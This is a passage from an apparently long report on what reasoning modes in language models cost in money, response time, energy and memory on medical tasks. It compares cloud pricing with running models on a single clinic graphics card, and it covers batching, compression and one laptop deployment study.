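However, models with low starting scores don't always gain much from reasoning. The smallest Ministral model scored lower in its reasoning version, and two small Qwen3 models recalled no more facts with reasoning on.

Larger models seem to gain more from longer reasoning. Oh and colleagues found that the larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 benefited more from a higher cap on reasoning length. The R1 versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters did worse than general-purpose models of similar size, perhaps because they had only learned to imitate the original R1's reasoning text. The larger gpt-oss model at low effort scored 0.552, compared with 0.536 for the smaller one at high effort, and used about a ninth of the computing time.

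## What reasoning costs in money, time and energy

The tokens a model writes while reasoning cost money, make the user wait and use electricity. Three formulas cover most of this. Let *T*<sub>in</sub> be the number of tokens in the question and its instructions, *T*<sub>r</sub> the number of reasoning tokens and *T*<sub>a</sub> the number of tokens in the final answer. Then

$$\text{price} = T_{in}\, r_{in} + (T_r + T_a)\, r_{out},$$

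$$\text{response time} = t_0 + \frac{T_r + T_a}{v},$$

$$\text{energy} = (T_r + T_a)\, e.$$

The provider's rates per input and output token are *r*<sub>in</sub> and *r*<sub>out</sub>, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the wait before the first token, *v* is the writing speed in tokens per second, and *e* is the energy used per token. The energy formula leaves out the energy used to read the question, which is small if the question is short. Turning on a reasoning mode mainly changes *T*<sub>r</sub>, which for a short question is often the largest number in all three formulas.

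### Why output tokens dominate the bill

Providers charge several times as much for output as for input. In mid-November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed OpenAI's mid-priced model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For the older GPT-5, *OpenAI API Pricing* gives $1.25 and $10. Output costs more because a model can process all the tokens of a question together, but each token of the reply takes another pass through the whole network.

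Output accounts for nearly all the cost of answering a short exam question. At GPT-5's rates, a 133-token question costs less than 0.02 cents to process, while 1,137 tokens of reasoning and answer cost 1.1 cents, 68 times as much.

Reasoning makes up a smaller share of the bill when the patient record is long. Reading a 20,000-token record costs 4 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, and 1,087 reasoning tokens add 1.1 cents, which raises the bill by about a quarter. Further questions about the same record are cheaper because the provider stores the processed text for a while and charges $0.10 per million tokens to reuse it. Rereading the record then costs 0.2 cents, and reasoning is again the largest cost.

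### The GPT-5 eye-medicine study

Antaki and colleagues recorded how many tokens GPT-5 used on their 260 ophthalmology questions at each effort level, which is the data needed to work out what an extra right answer costs. The model had to give the letter of its answer and a one-sentence justification, which took about 50 tokens at every level. The costs below come from those token counts and GPT-5's rates. The paper rounds them to $0.002, $0.005 and $0.012.

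| Reasoning effort | Right answers | Reasoning tokens per question | Cost per question | Cost of a million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 247 (95.0%) | 172 | $0.0024 | $2,390 |
| Medium | 248 (95.4%) | 437 | $0.0050 | $5,040 |
| High | 251 (96.5%) | 1,087 | $0.0115 | $11,530 |

High effort cost 0.915 cents more per question than low effort and gave four more right answers. In dollars, each extra right answer cost

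$$\frac{260 \times 0.00915}{251 - 247} \approx 0.59.$$

For a million questions, high effort would cost about $9,150 more and give about 15,000 more right answers, provided the gain isn't due to chance. If the true gain were half a percentage point, each extra right answer would cost $1.83.

Three of the four extra correct answers came from the 106 questions on interpreting findings or managing a patient, and one came from the 154 recall questions. If both kinds used the same number of tokens per question, each extra correct answer cost about 32 cents on the interpretation and management questions and $1.41 on the recall questions. The counts are tiny, but the direction fits the argument that reasoning helps mostly on multi-step questions.

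Choosing a better model was a cheaper way to gain accuracy than raising the effort. GPT-5 mini at low effort got 241 questions right for less than a twentieth of a cent each. GPT-5 at low effort got six more right, at 8 to 10 cents for each extra one. Raising GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, from low to high effort increased its right answers from 201 to 216, at about 1.5 cents per extra answer. But nano at high effort wrote about 2,400 tokens per question, cost at least twice as much as mini at low effort and got 25 fewer questions right. Antaki's group recommends mini at low effort as the best low-cost choice.

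At high effort, OpenAI's older o1 wrote fewer tokens than GPT-5, but its higher price per token brought the cost to 5.1 cents per question, more than four times GPT-5's. It got only 241 questions right.

The study has little data on turning reasoning off altogether. GPT-5 produced no reasoning tokens at its "minimal" effort level, but the researchers dropped that level after a trial on 26 questions, in which GPT-5 got 22 right at minimal effort and all 26 at low effort. If the answer at minimal effort was also about 50 tokens long, it cost about $0.0007, and each of the four extra right answers at low effort cost about one cent. This suggests that the first 170 or so reasoning tokens helped far more than the next 900. But the trial was too small to trust the exact price, and GPT-5 got only 24 right at high effort.

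### The same questions at late-2026 prices

The next table applies newer rates to the token counts from the 2025 study. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's flagship at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for its cheap model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Model | A million questions, low effort | A million questions, high effort | Each extra right answer |
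|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,390 | $11,530 | $0.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $124 | $582 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2,490 | $11,630 | $0.59 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $9,940 | $46,540 | $2.38 |

GPT-6.2 Sol's bill is almost the same as GPT-5's because their output rates are the same. Rates for a given tier can also drop quickly. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that both models launched at no more than half their predecessors' prices.

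The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes that the newer models would write as many tokens as GPT-5 and gain the same four correct answers, and neither is likely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes at low effort, which leaves fewer for longer reasoning to correct and raises the cost of each correction.

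### How many tokens different models use

A low price per token doesn't help much if the model writes many tokens. On the checkable Medmarks tests, Warner and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, each used fewer than 500 tokens per question. GLM 4.7, the best open-weight model in the suite, used more than 2,700 and had a slightly lower win rate than GPT-5.2 (0.620 against 0.624).

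Some commercial models also reasoned at length. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost roughly ten times as much per question as the other commercial models, which the group attributes to how much they reasoned. Gemini ranked first, but Grok 4 scored below GPT-5.1, the cheapest of the five commercial models. The open-weight gpt-oss 120b at medium effort used nearly as few tokens as the two GPT-5 models but had a clearly lower win rate (0.577).

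There is no price list for a model that someone runs on their own machines. Warner's group therefore multiplied the computing time by $2 per hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, roughly what it costs to rent one. By this estimate, GLM 4.7 cost 0.77 cents per answer, more than the cheapest commercial models. The totals imply about 122,000 answers per model, which gives these costs for reasoning and direct versions:

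| Model | Cost per 1,000 answers, less reasoning → more | Cost multiplied by | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, instruct → reasoning | $0.23 → $0.48 | 2.0 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, instruct → reasoning | $0.30 → $1.27 | 4.2 | +0.020 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, instruct → reasoning | $0.15 → $1.34 | 8.8 | +0.051 |
| gpt-oss 120b, low → high effort | $0.04 → $0.64 | 15 | +0.034 |

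The cost multipliers are large, but even the most expensive reasoning version in the table costs less than a seventh of a cent per answer. Win rates only rank the models, so these figures don't give a price per correction like the one for GPT-5.

Training can also shorten a model's reasoning. Baichuan M3, a medical model built on Qwen3 235B, reasoned much less than the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, so it cost about 0.39 cents per answer instead of 0.66 cents. Its win rate was almost the same (0.598 against 0.603).

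Some of the local cost estimates are probably too high because the serving software was not tuned. But the local estimates also leave out any time the chips sat idle, which would raise the costs.

### How batching changes the cost per question

Batching means generating many replies at the same time on one chip. For each new token, the chip has to load the model's parameters from memory, which takes much of the time. If fifty replies are in progress, one load serves all fifty. The cost of a question is then

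$$\text{cost per question} = \frac{\text{hourly price of the hardware}}{\text{questions finished per hour}}.$$

If a chip costs $2 an hour and takes 25 seconds to write a reasoned reply, working on one question at a time, each reply costs about 1.4 cents. If it works on fifty questions at once and each reply takes 50 seconds, it finishes one reply per second on average. The cost falls to about 0.06 cents per reply, but users wait twice as long.

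Medmarks benefited from batching on this scale. The gpt-oss 120b model at medium effort needed 5.5 chip-hours for all its answers, or about 0.16 seconds of chip time each. A chip handling one conversation at a time would never run that fast. A clinic that sends one question every few minutes does not get this benefit and pays for an idle chip in between. Long reasoning also makes batching less effective, because the chip has to keep each unfinished reply in memory and can hold fewer of them as they grow.

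Commercial providers batch requests from many customers, and some pass on part of the saving to customers who can wait for results. CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, reports that OpenAI's batch service charges half the standard rates for GPT-6 Astra. A discount of that size would cut the price of an extra right answer in the GPT-5 example from 59 cents to about 30. Batch service suits work such as coding a month of records overnight, but not questions a doctor asks during an appointment.

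### How long the user waits

A user normally gets no part of the answer until the model has finished reasoning. *SynapseRoute* (2025) found that a hybrid model's reasoning mode wrote an average of 799 tokens on medical questions and took 17.2 seconds, or about 46 tokens per second. At that speed, GPT-5 would take about 5 seconds at low effort and about 25 seconds at high effort, and GLM 4.7 would take nearly a minute to write its 2,700 tokens.

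The difference is greatest when the answer is short. In the German tumour-coding study, Lenz and colleagues limited direct answers to 20 tokens, since a code such as C34.2 needs only a few. The Qwen3 models took 0.05 to 0.19 seconds per question without reasoning and 7.9 to 37 seconds with it, so reasoning was more than 100 times slower. One pass through all 2,024 diagnoses would take between two and seven minutes with direct answers and between 4 and 21 hours with reasoning. Reasoning did not improve exact coding accuracy.

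Training on the code catalogues, which did improve accuracy, also made the models slightly faster (0.04 to 0.15 seconds). But training Qwen3-14B took a one-off 86 hours on one Nvidia A40 chip, enough time for the chip to produce roughly 8,000 to 39,000 reasoned answers at the speeds above. The Mainz hospital had about 2,000 distinct descriptions to code from 2023 and the first half of 2024. The reason to train is therefore accuracy, since at that volume the training would take years to save as much computing time as it used.

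When a doctor waits for the answer, the doctor's time can cost far more than the tokens. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, timed eight radiologists at Heidelberg while they labelled scan reports. Their 33 hours of work cost about €1,230, or roughly one cent per second. At that rate, a doctor who sits idle for 20 seconds costs the hospital about 20 cents, while the additional reasoning tokens at GPT-5's high effort cost less than one cent. The 59 cents for an extra right answer is about a minute of a radiologist's pay, which is worth spending if a wrong answer would take longer than that to notice and correct. A wrong answer that nobody notices could cost much more.

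### Energy per token

The energy formula assumes that every token uses the same amount of energy, and measurements support that. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the electricity used by a whole machine with Nvidia Blackwell chips as it ran a model with reasoning on and off. The test problems came from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and MATH-500, an easier set.

| Test | Reasoning | Tokens per problem | Energy per token | Energy per problem |
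|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Off | 5,991 | 29.75 J | 178 kJ |
| AIME | On | 10,506 | 29.80 J | 313 kJ |
| MATH-500 | Off | 1,488 | 29.68 J | 44 kJ |
| MATH-500 | On | 1,800 | 29.76 J | 54 kJ |

Energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between the two modes, so the extra energy came almost entirely from the extra text. Even with reasoning off, the model wrote thousands of tokens working through the problems in its visible reply, so turning reasoning on added only 75% to the energy for AIME and 21% for MATH-500. In medical tests where the direct answer is one letter, turning reasoning on can multiply the energy many times.

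The chip that runs the model used about 59% of the machine's electricity, so studies that measure only this chip considerably understate the total.

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) tested small models on a consumer graphics card. Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, which reasons by default, used about ten times as much energy per prompt as models with a similar design, though other differences between the models may have contributed. The paper links this result to a theoretical prediction that energy grows with the square of the reply's length, because the model rereads stored data about all earlier tokens for each new one. The Blackwell measurements show no sign of this growth, as energy per token was nearly the same for replies of 1,500 tokens and about 10,000 tokens. The simple formula should therefore be adequate for the reply lengths that are usual in medical questions.

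### Energy on medical exam questions

*Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) measured both the energy use and the accuracy of 13 small open-weight models on medical questions. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma families and had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU. Each model ran on one Nvidia A40 chip, first as released and then after further training on medical questions. Software read the chip's power draw every 15 seconds, estimated the power draw of the processor and memory, and multiplied the total by the running time.

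The study did not compare models with reasoning on and off. On three of the four tests, the models wrote nothing, and a program picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Only the MMLU questions required the model to write the chosen option. The results are best read as the energy needed for the shortest possible direct answers. The table shows seven of the models and the energy each used for one complete run through the tests.

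| Model | Accuracy as released → after training | Energy in kWh as released → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 24.9% → 27.3% | 0.015 → 0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.7% → 43.8% | 0.012 → 0.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9% → 61.3% | 0.022 → 0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% → 70.7% | 0.038 → 0.060 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% → 74.2% | 0.040 → 0.054 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1% → 76.9% | 0.066 → 0.064 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.7% → 81.0% | 0.077 → 0.089 |

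Accuracy generally rose with model size, but energy use rose faster. Among the trained Qwen3 models, the 14-billion-parameter version was 64% more accurate in relative terms than the 0.6-billion-parameter version and used 187% more energy. As released, however, Qwen3-8B used 65% more energy than Qwen3-4B and was slightly less accurate.

Sudhi's group also combined the two measures into a single score. They rescaled accuracy so that the worst result in the study counts as 0 and the best as 1, did the same for energy saved, and computed the distance from a perfect model:

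$$D = \sqrt{(1 - A)^2 + (1 - E)^2}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B as released has *A* = 0.797 and *E* = 0.663, which gives it a distance of 0.39, the second best. Llama-3.2-3B has the best distance, 0.38, although it gets nearly 40% of the questions wrong. The trained Qwen3-14B is the most accurate model, but its distance is 1.0 and it receives the second-lowest of five ratings.

This weighting makes little sense for medicine. Switching from Llama-3.2-3B to the trained Qwen3-14B uses 0.067 kilowatt-hours more over the entire set of tests, about two cents at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and yields hundreds more right answers. The researchers do note that users can give accuracy more weight.

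The energy that reasoning would add can be roughly estimated because Lenz's group used the same type of chip, an A40. It draws at most 300 watts, so the 7.9 to 37 seconds that a reasoned answer took on the coding task correspond to at most 2.4 to 11 kilojoules. Qwen3-14B as released needed between 40 and 75 joules per exam question. That range is wide because the paper's figures for the number of test questions are inconsistent, allowing totals from about 3,800 to 7,000. On these numbers, reasoning could take anywhere from 30 to nearly 300 times as much energy as picking an option directly, though even 11 kilojoules is only about 3 watt-hours, or a tenth of a cent of electricity. The tasks differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

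### Labelling radiology reports

Labelling means turning a written report into a list of findings, for example to train other software. It resembles the extraction tasks on which sceptics expect reasoning to add little, and the evidence on energy mostly supports their view.

AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026), a news report from a radiology conference, describes a comparison of four small versions of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. Dharmam Savani and a team from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital had the models label 3,660 chest X-ray reports for 13 diseases and checked the results against radiologists' labels.

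The Qwen2.5 models matched or beat the reasoning models on most measures. At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning models' F1 score was about 1.5% higher in relative terms, or about 0.01 above Qwen2.5's 0.68. That gain would be hard to justify because it took two to three times the energy. Using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instead raised the score to 0.80. These results come from a conference talk and at best compare related models, not the same model with reasoning on and off, so they can't establish that a reasoning mode never helps with labelling.

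Fink and colleagues measured a related task but did not compare models with reasoning on and off. They used 2,923 reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, which doctors had written on a template with 14 fields. A report counted as right only if all 14 labels were correct. The researchers ran 18 open-weight models on a workstation and four GPT-4 variants over the internet. They also wrote fixed rules that looked for the template's standard phrases.

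| Method | Reports entirely right | Time per report | CO₂ per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 40 seconds | Not measured |
| Fixed rules | 91.3% | Under 1 millisecond | Not measured |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.6% | 3.3 seconds | 0.09 g |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.6% | 8.3 seconds | 0.23 g |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.5% | 11.9 seconds | 0.33 g |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 24.6 seconds | 0.70 g |

Increasing model size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters nearly quadrupled emissions and raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. A further increase to 32 billion doubled emissions again and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, though that drop may be due to chance.

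The best results came from using rules for every field they could handle and a language model only for the rest. With this approach, average accuracy across the 22 models rose from 85.1% to 98.5%. The open-weight models' median emissions for the whole set fell from 0.82 to 0.12 kilograms of CO₂, and the median time fell from 6.7 hours to one hour.

The accuracy gain is probably overstated, because the answer key favours the rules. The researchers built the key from the rules' own output, and radiologists checked only the fields that the rules had flagged as unreadable. If the rules misread a field without flagging it, the error went into the key, and a language model that read the field correctly was marked wrong. The savings in time and emissions don't depend on the key, but they include only the electricity used while the models were running, not cooling, idle machines or the work of writing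 and maintaining the rules.

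## Whether clinics with little hardware or money can use reasoning modes

A clinic that can pay a cloud provider about a cent per reasoned answer can easily use reasoning modes. Other clinics have rules against sending patient data outside, an unreliable internet connection, or a single computer with one modest graphics card. Published speeds suggest that a cheap card can handle the reasoning of a small clinic, though some people argue that long outputs fill the memory and make users wait too long. Others argue that reasoning makes modest hardware useful, because it lets a small model perform as well as a large one that wouldn't fit. Accuracy is the bigger problem, since the smallest models still make many more mistakes than cloud models do.

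### Why hospitals keep data on-premises

Some hospitals can't use cloud models. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. Most medical record systems in Japan run inside closed networks. Hokkaido processes patient data only inside its own network, so its staff can't call an outside model. Speech recognition also runs on the hospital's server, because the browser's version would send patients' voices outside the network.

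Knoop and Holtmann (2026) point out in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* that smaller organizations worry about leaks and about privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR and the American HIPAA. Neither law bans cloud services outright, but some institutions would rather not depend on a provider's promises.

Well-funded hospitals can buy the hardware they need. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital server with eight Nvidia A100 cards, isolated from outside networks by separate network zones. Hokkaido uses eight H200 cards, a newer type, to run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters.

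Kimi scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing exam with reasoning on and 472 with it off. On the 2025 exam, it scored 474 and 453. The other two open-weight models Enda and colleagues tested gained 17 to 38 points from reasoning. Kimi would have passed the 2026 exam either way, because losing only 28 points in total can't put a model below the pass mark in either part. A hospital with enough hardware to run Kimi can therefore turn reasoning off at busy times and lose little accuracy, at least on exam questions.

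### How reasoning fills the memory

A graphics card has to hold the model's parameters, or weights, in memory, along with a store of intermediate results called the KV cache.

A model's weights take a fixed amount of space, roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB in the usual 16-bit format and about 4 GB when compressed to 4 bits. The files can be somewhat larger than this estimate. Kimi K2.6's files take 595 GB, compared with about 514 GB expected at 4 bits.

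To write each token, a model needs intermediate results for all the tokens before it. The software stores these in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, and the cache grows with every token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, or about 0.13 MB at two bytes each. An answer with 8,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 1 GB, and one with 16,000 takes about 2 GB. The software frees the space only when the answer is finished.

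Let *M* be the card's memory, *W* the space that the weights and the software take up, and *k* the cache needed per token. If a request has *T*<sub>in</sub> input tokens, *T*<sub>r</sub> reasoning tokens and *T*<sub>a</sub> answer tokens, the number of requests that fit at once is

$$n = \frac{M - W}{k\,(T_{in} + T_r + T_a)}.$$

*ReasonAlloc* (2026) measured this limit on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The small R1 model could write four answers at once when each was about 8,000 tokens long, but only two at 16,000. At the longer length, the card produced about 40 tokens per second in total, so two answers would take nearly 14 minutes.

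*ReasonAlloc* proposes keeping only the most useful parts of the cache. With cache space for 1,024 tokens per answer, the card generated eight long answers at once, at 219 tokens per second. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 89.2% to 86.2%. None of these studies tested the method on medical questions.

Reasoning also makes memory demand less predictable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, compared ordinary models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The ordinary models typically used less than 3% of the memory set aside for the cache. In extreme cases, the reasoning versions' use swung between 3% and 70%, because many long answers built up together and then finished. When the cache is full, new requests have to wait, which lowers the system's total output, as *KARA* (2026) also notes.

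### One graphics card in a clinic

Knoop and Holtmann measured how fast consumer graphics cards run Qwen3-8B, compressed to 4 bits. In one test, requests had about 2,000 input tokens, enough for a question and a page or two of notes. On an RTX 5060 Ti, a $500 card with 16 GB of memory, eight simultaneous users each got about 34 tokens per second, and the first token appeared after 0.3 seconds.

They ran the model with reasoning off and capped its replies at 512 tokens, so the effect of reasoning has to be calculated. The table assumes that the final answer is 250 tokens and that the weights and software take half the card's memory. The second row's 800 reasoning tokens are about the average for a hybrid model on medical questions in the SynapseRoute study. The third row's 2,700 is close to what GLM 4.7 used per question in Medmarks.

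| Reasoning tokens | Requests that fit at once | Time per answer | Answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reasoning off) | 24 | 8 seconds | 3,800 |
| 800 | 17 | 31 seconds | 900 |
| 2,700 | 10 | 87 seconds | 320 |
| 10,000 | 4 | About 5 minutes | Fewer than 93 |

Ten clinicians who each ask a question every five minutes would send 120 questions an hour. The $500 card can handle that load even with 2,700 reasoning tokens per question, but each clinician would wait half a minute or more for an answer. A $2,000 RTX 5090 serving 16 users at once would cut the wait from 31 seconds to about 18.

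At a hospital, 500 such clinicians would ask 6,000 questions an hour. The hospital would need two of the cheap cards with reasoning off and seven with 800 reasoning tokens per question, so the claim that long outputs strain the hardware is right for larger institutions.

The times with reasoning are somewhat too short, because a card generates text more slowly as each request grows. But the estimate of how many requests fit agrees with Knoop and Holtmann's measurements. By the same formula, about 21 of their test requests should fit on the 16 GB card. The first token took 0.4 seconds with 16 simultaneous requests and nearly 10 seconds with 32, as expected if some of the requests were waiting for memory.

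Questions that arrive all at once are harder to serve than the same number spread over an hour. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) found that an RTX 5090 running a compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B was about as fast as leading cloud services for light use, but its efficiency fell sharply when many users sent requests together. According to the paper, real users rarely do this at exactly the same moment. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one difficult question could also delay other questions, because each batch started only after every answer in the previous one was finished. Current serving software can start a new question as soon as any answer ends, which avoids much of that delay.

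A clinic with no graphics card can run a model on an ordinary processor, though the amount of main memory limits which models fit. According to *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model run this way is too slow for live conversation but usable for work that can wait, such as overnight batches. Reasoning would make it several times slower. Even with a graphics card, Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026) turned reasoning off in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* when testing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics, because the reasoning could use up much of the output limit before the model answered.

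### Small reasoning models against larger ones

The best evidence for the view that clinics with little hardware or money can use reasoning modes comes from Medmarks. Warner and colleagues grouped their models by size and found that Qwen3 models with reasoning beat the average of the next larger class. This comparison used win rates rather than accuracy.

| Qwen3 model with reasoning | Win rate | Average of the next larger class |
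|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.483 | 0.455 (7 to 19 billion parameters) |
| 14B | 0.544 | 0.502 (20 to 40 billion) |
| 30B-A3B | 0.564 | 0.546 (over 40 billion, on one server) |

The group's full ranking gives slightly different values for the same models, such as 0.489 for the 4B, but the pattern is the same.

Reasoning deserves only part of the credit, because Qwen3 models are strong even without it. In the full ranking, the 30B-A3B model scored 0.532 when it answered directly, 0.030 above the average for its class. Reasoning added 0.027, which took it past the average of the larger class. Some weak models also pull down the class averages. Other small reasoning models did much worse than Qwen3 4B. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.355, and the reasoning version of Ministral 3B scored 0.374.

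A more useful comparison is between a small model that reasons and a specific larger model that answers directly. The next table gives the computing time, in H100 hours, for all the checkable tests.

| Smaller model, reasoning on | Win rate | Hours | Larger model, answering directly | Win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.502 | 12.4 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.537 | 11.3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.536 | 19.7 |
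| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.559 | 29.1 | Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 0.569 | 18.6 |

Qwen3 8B with reasoning matches a model four times its size, using about twice the computing time and a quarter of the memory for the weights. This tradeoff suits a clinic, whose graphics card is short of memory but idle for most of the day. The first two larger models are older than the small models they are compared with, which makes the small ones look better. In the last row, where both models come from the same developer and year, the larger one is still slightly ahead.

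On the 87 clinical text tasks that Wu and colleagues tested, Qwen3 8B with reasoning on scored 40.0, about the same as the 235B model answering directly (39.2). With reasoning on, the 235B model scored 41.6, so the 8B model caught up only when the larger model answered directly.

The smallest model doesn't always need the least computing time. In Medmarks, Qwen3 4B needed twice as many computing hours as Qwen3 8B (24.5 against 12.4) and scored lower, probably because it generated more text. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b outscored both in less than a quarter of the computing time. OpenAI designed it to run in 16 GB of memory, so it fits on the $500 card, but its weights leave little room for the cache. When Knoop and Holtmann sent that card 32 short requests at once, the first token took more than seven seconds to appear.

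### What compression does to a reasoning model

A clinic usually has to compress a model to fit it on a consumer graphics card. Warner's group tested compression on Qwen3 30B-A3B. The memory figures are calculated from the number of parameters.

| Format | Memory for the weights | Direct answering | Reasoning mode | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (uncompressed) | About 60 GB | 0.532 | 0.559 | +0.027 |
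| 8-bit | About 30 GB | 0.532 | 0.559 | +0.027 |
| 4-bit | About 15 GB | 0.525 | 0.531 | +0.006 |

Compression to 8 bits caused no measurable loss in performance. At 4 bits, the model lost four fifths of its gain from reasoning and did no better than the uncompressed model answering directly. At that compression, reasoning still took about 65% more computing time than direct answering. A clinic would need the 4-bit version, because the 8-bit version doesn't fit on a 24 GB card and would leave a 32 GB card almost no room for the cache.

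One possible reason is that small errors from compression build up over a long stretch of reasoning. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that one 4-bit method lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by about 3% or less on most tests, but by 15% to 25% on competition mathematics. Two other 4-bit methods preserved its accuracy but nearly doubled the time per answer. The effect therefore depends on the method, and results from one model in Medmarks aren't enough to tell how much accuracy a clinic would lose. OpenAI originally released gpt-oss in a 4-bit format, so its published scores already include any loss.

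Compressing the cache is riskier. Knoop and Holtmann used an 8-bit cache to fit longer texts onto small cards, citing tests in which it preserved more than 99% of accuracy. When Li and colleagues used an 8-bit cache with reasoning models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were hardly affected, but the 7-billion-parameter model almost completely stopped giving right answers. A clinic that follows advice written for ordinary models could break a small reasoning model without noticing, so it should test the model on a few hundred questions with known answers after every such change.

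### A laptop in Hanzhong

A study from Hanzhong Central Hospital in Shaanxi, China, comes closest to testing the conditions of a poorly equipped clinic. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) installed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory, chosen to resemble the hardware of small and medium-sized clinics. They compared the model with two cloud models on 1,000 MedQA questions.

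| | Local R1 8B, 4-bit | DeepSeek-R1, cloud | o3-mini at high effort, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55.0% | 89.5% | 78.2% |
| Median time per answer | 16 seconds | 27 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Slowest 5% took more than | 51 seconds | 111 seconds | 27 seconds |
| First attempts that failed | 0.2% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

The local model almost never failed to respond, but it answered 45% of the questions wrong. To see how bad a connection would have to be to make it the better choice, suppose that every failed request to the cloud gives no answer at all. DeepSeek-R1 would still produce more right answers than the laptop until

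$$1 - \frac{55.0}{89.5} \approx 39\%$$

of its requests failed. Even that comparison is generous to the laptop, since no answer is often safer than a wrong one. The local model makes sense when there is no connection for hours at a time, or when the data can't leave the building.

Long reasoning may also have caused more of the failures than the network did. He and colleagues counted a request as failed if it took more than 120 seconds, and about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's requests took more than 111 seconds, so some of its "connection failures" were probably long answers. Over a poor connection, a shorter thinking budget might prevent more failures than a better connection would.

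Giving the laptop model passages from 18 medical textbooks raised its score only from 55.0% to 56.8%, a gain that may be due to chance, and made it 40% slower. The study didn't run any model with reasoning off, so it can't show whether reasoning helped. Its results are also weak evidence about small models in general, because the one it used is a poor choice for medicine. R1's small versions did worse than general-purpose models of similar size in tests by Oh and colleagues. A newer model on the same laptop might well do better.

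China was an upper-middle-income country by the World Bank's 2025 classification, and Hanzhong has a large central hospital. None of these studies measured cost, delay or connection failures in a low-income country. Knoop and Holtmann's speeds should hold for the same card anywhere, but their calculations use American retail and electricity prices and assume a steady power supply. These studies don't provide figures for clinics that lose power for part of each day or wait months for a replacement card.

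### Buying a card or buying tokens

Where the rules allow cloud services, the choice between them and a local server depends partly on cost. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) describes a mid-sized hospital that sends 648,000 requests a day. A four-card server that can handle them costs $150,000, less than a quarter of the hospital's yearly cloud bill. But the ten clinicians in the earlier example would send only about 960 requests in an eight-hour day. At the same price per request, their cloud bill would be around $900 a year, and the server would take well over a century to pay for itself.

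The choice is closer for a $500 card. At the rates for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model, the clinic would pay about $0.31 a day with reasoning off and $0.70 with 800 reasoning tokens per question. The card would pay for itself in about four years without reasoning and two years with it, ignoring electricity, the rest of the computer and maintenance time. Longer outputs strengthen the case for owning hardware because each extra token costs the owner almost nothing.

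This assumes that cloud prices stay where they are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that continued, and the clinic kept switching to the cheapest model of the same quality, its yearly bill of *c* ≈ $254 would shrink so fast that all its future payments together would come to

$$\int_0^\infty c\,13^{-t}\,dt = \frac{c}{\ln 13} \approx \$99.$$

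If cloud prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the $500 card would never pay for itself. Prices won't fall that fast forever, but even if the fall stopped after one year, the card would take about 22 years to recover its cost. A clinic that can use the cloud therefore has little financial reason to buy hardware for this purpose.

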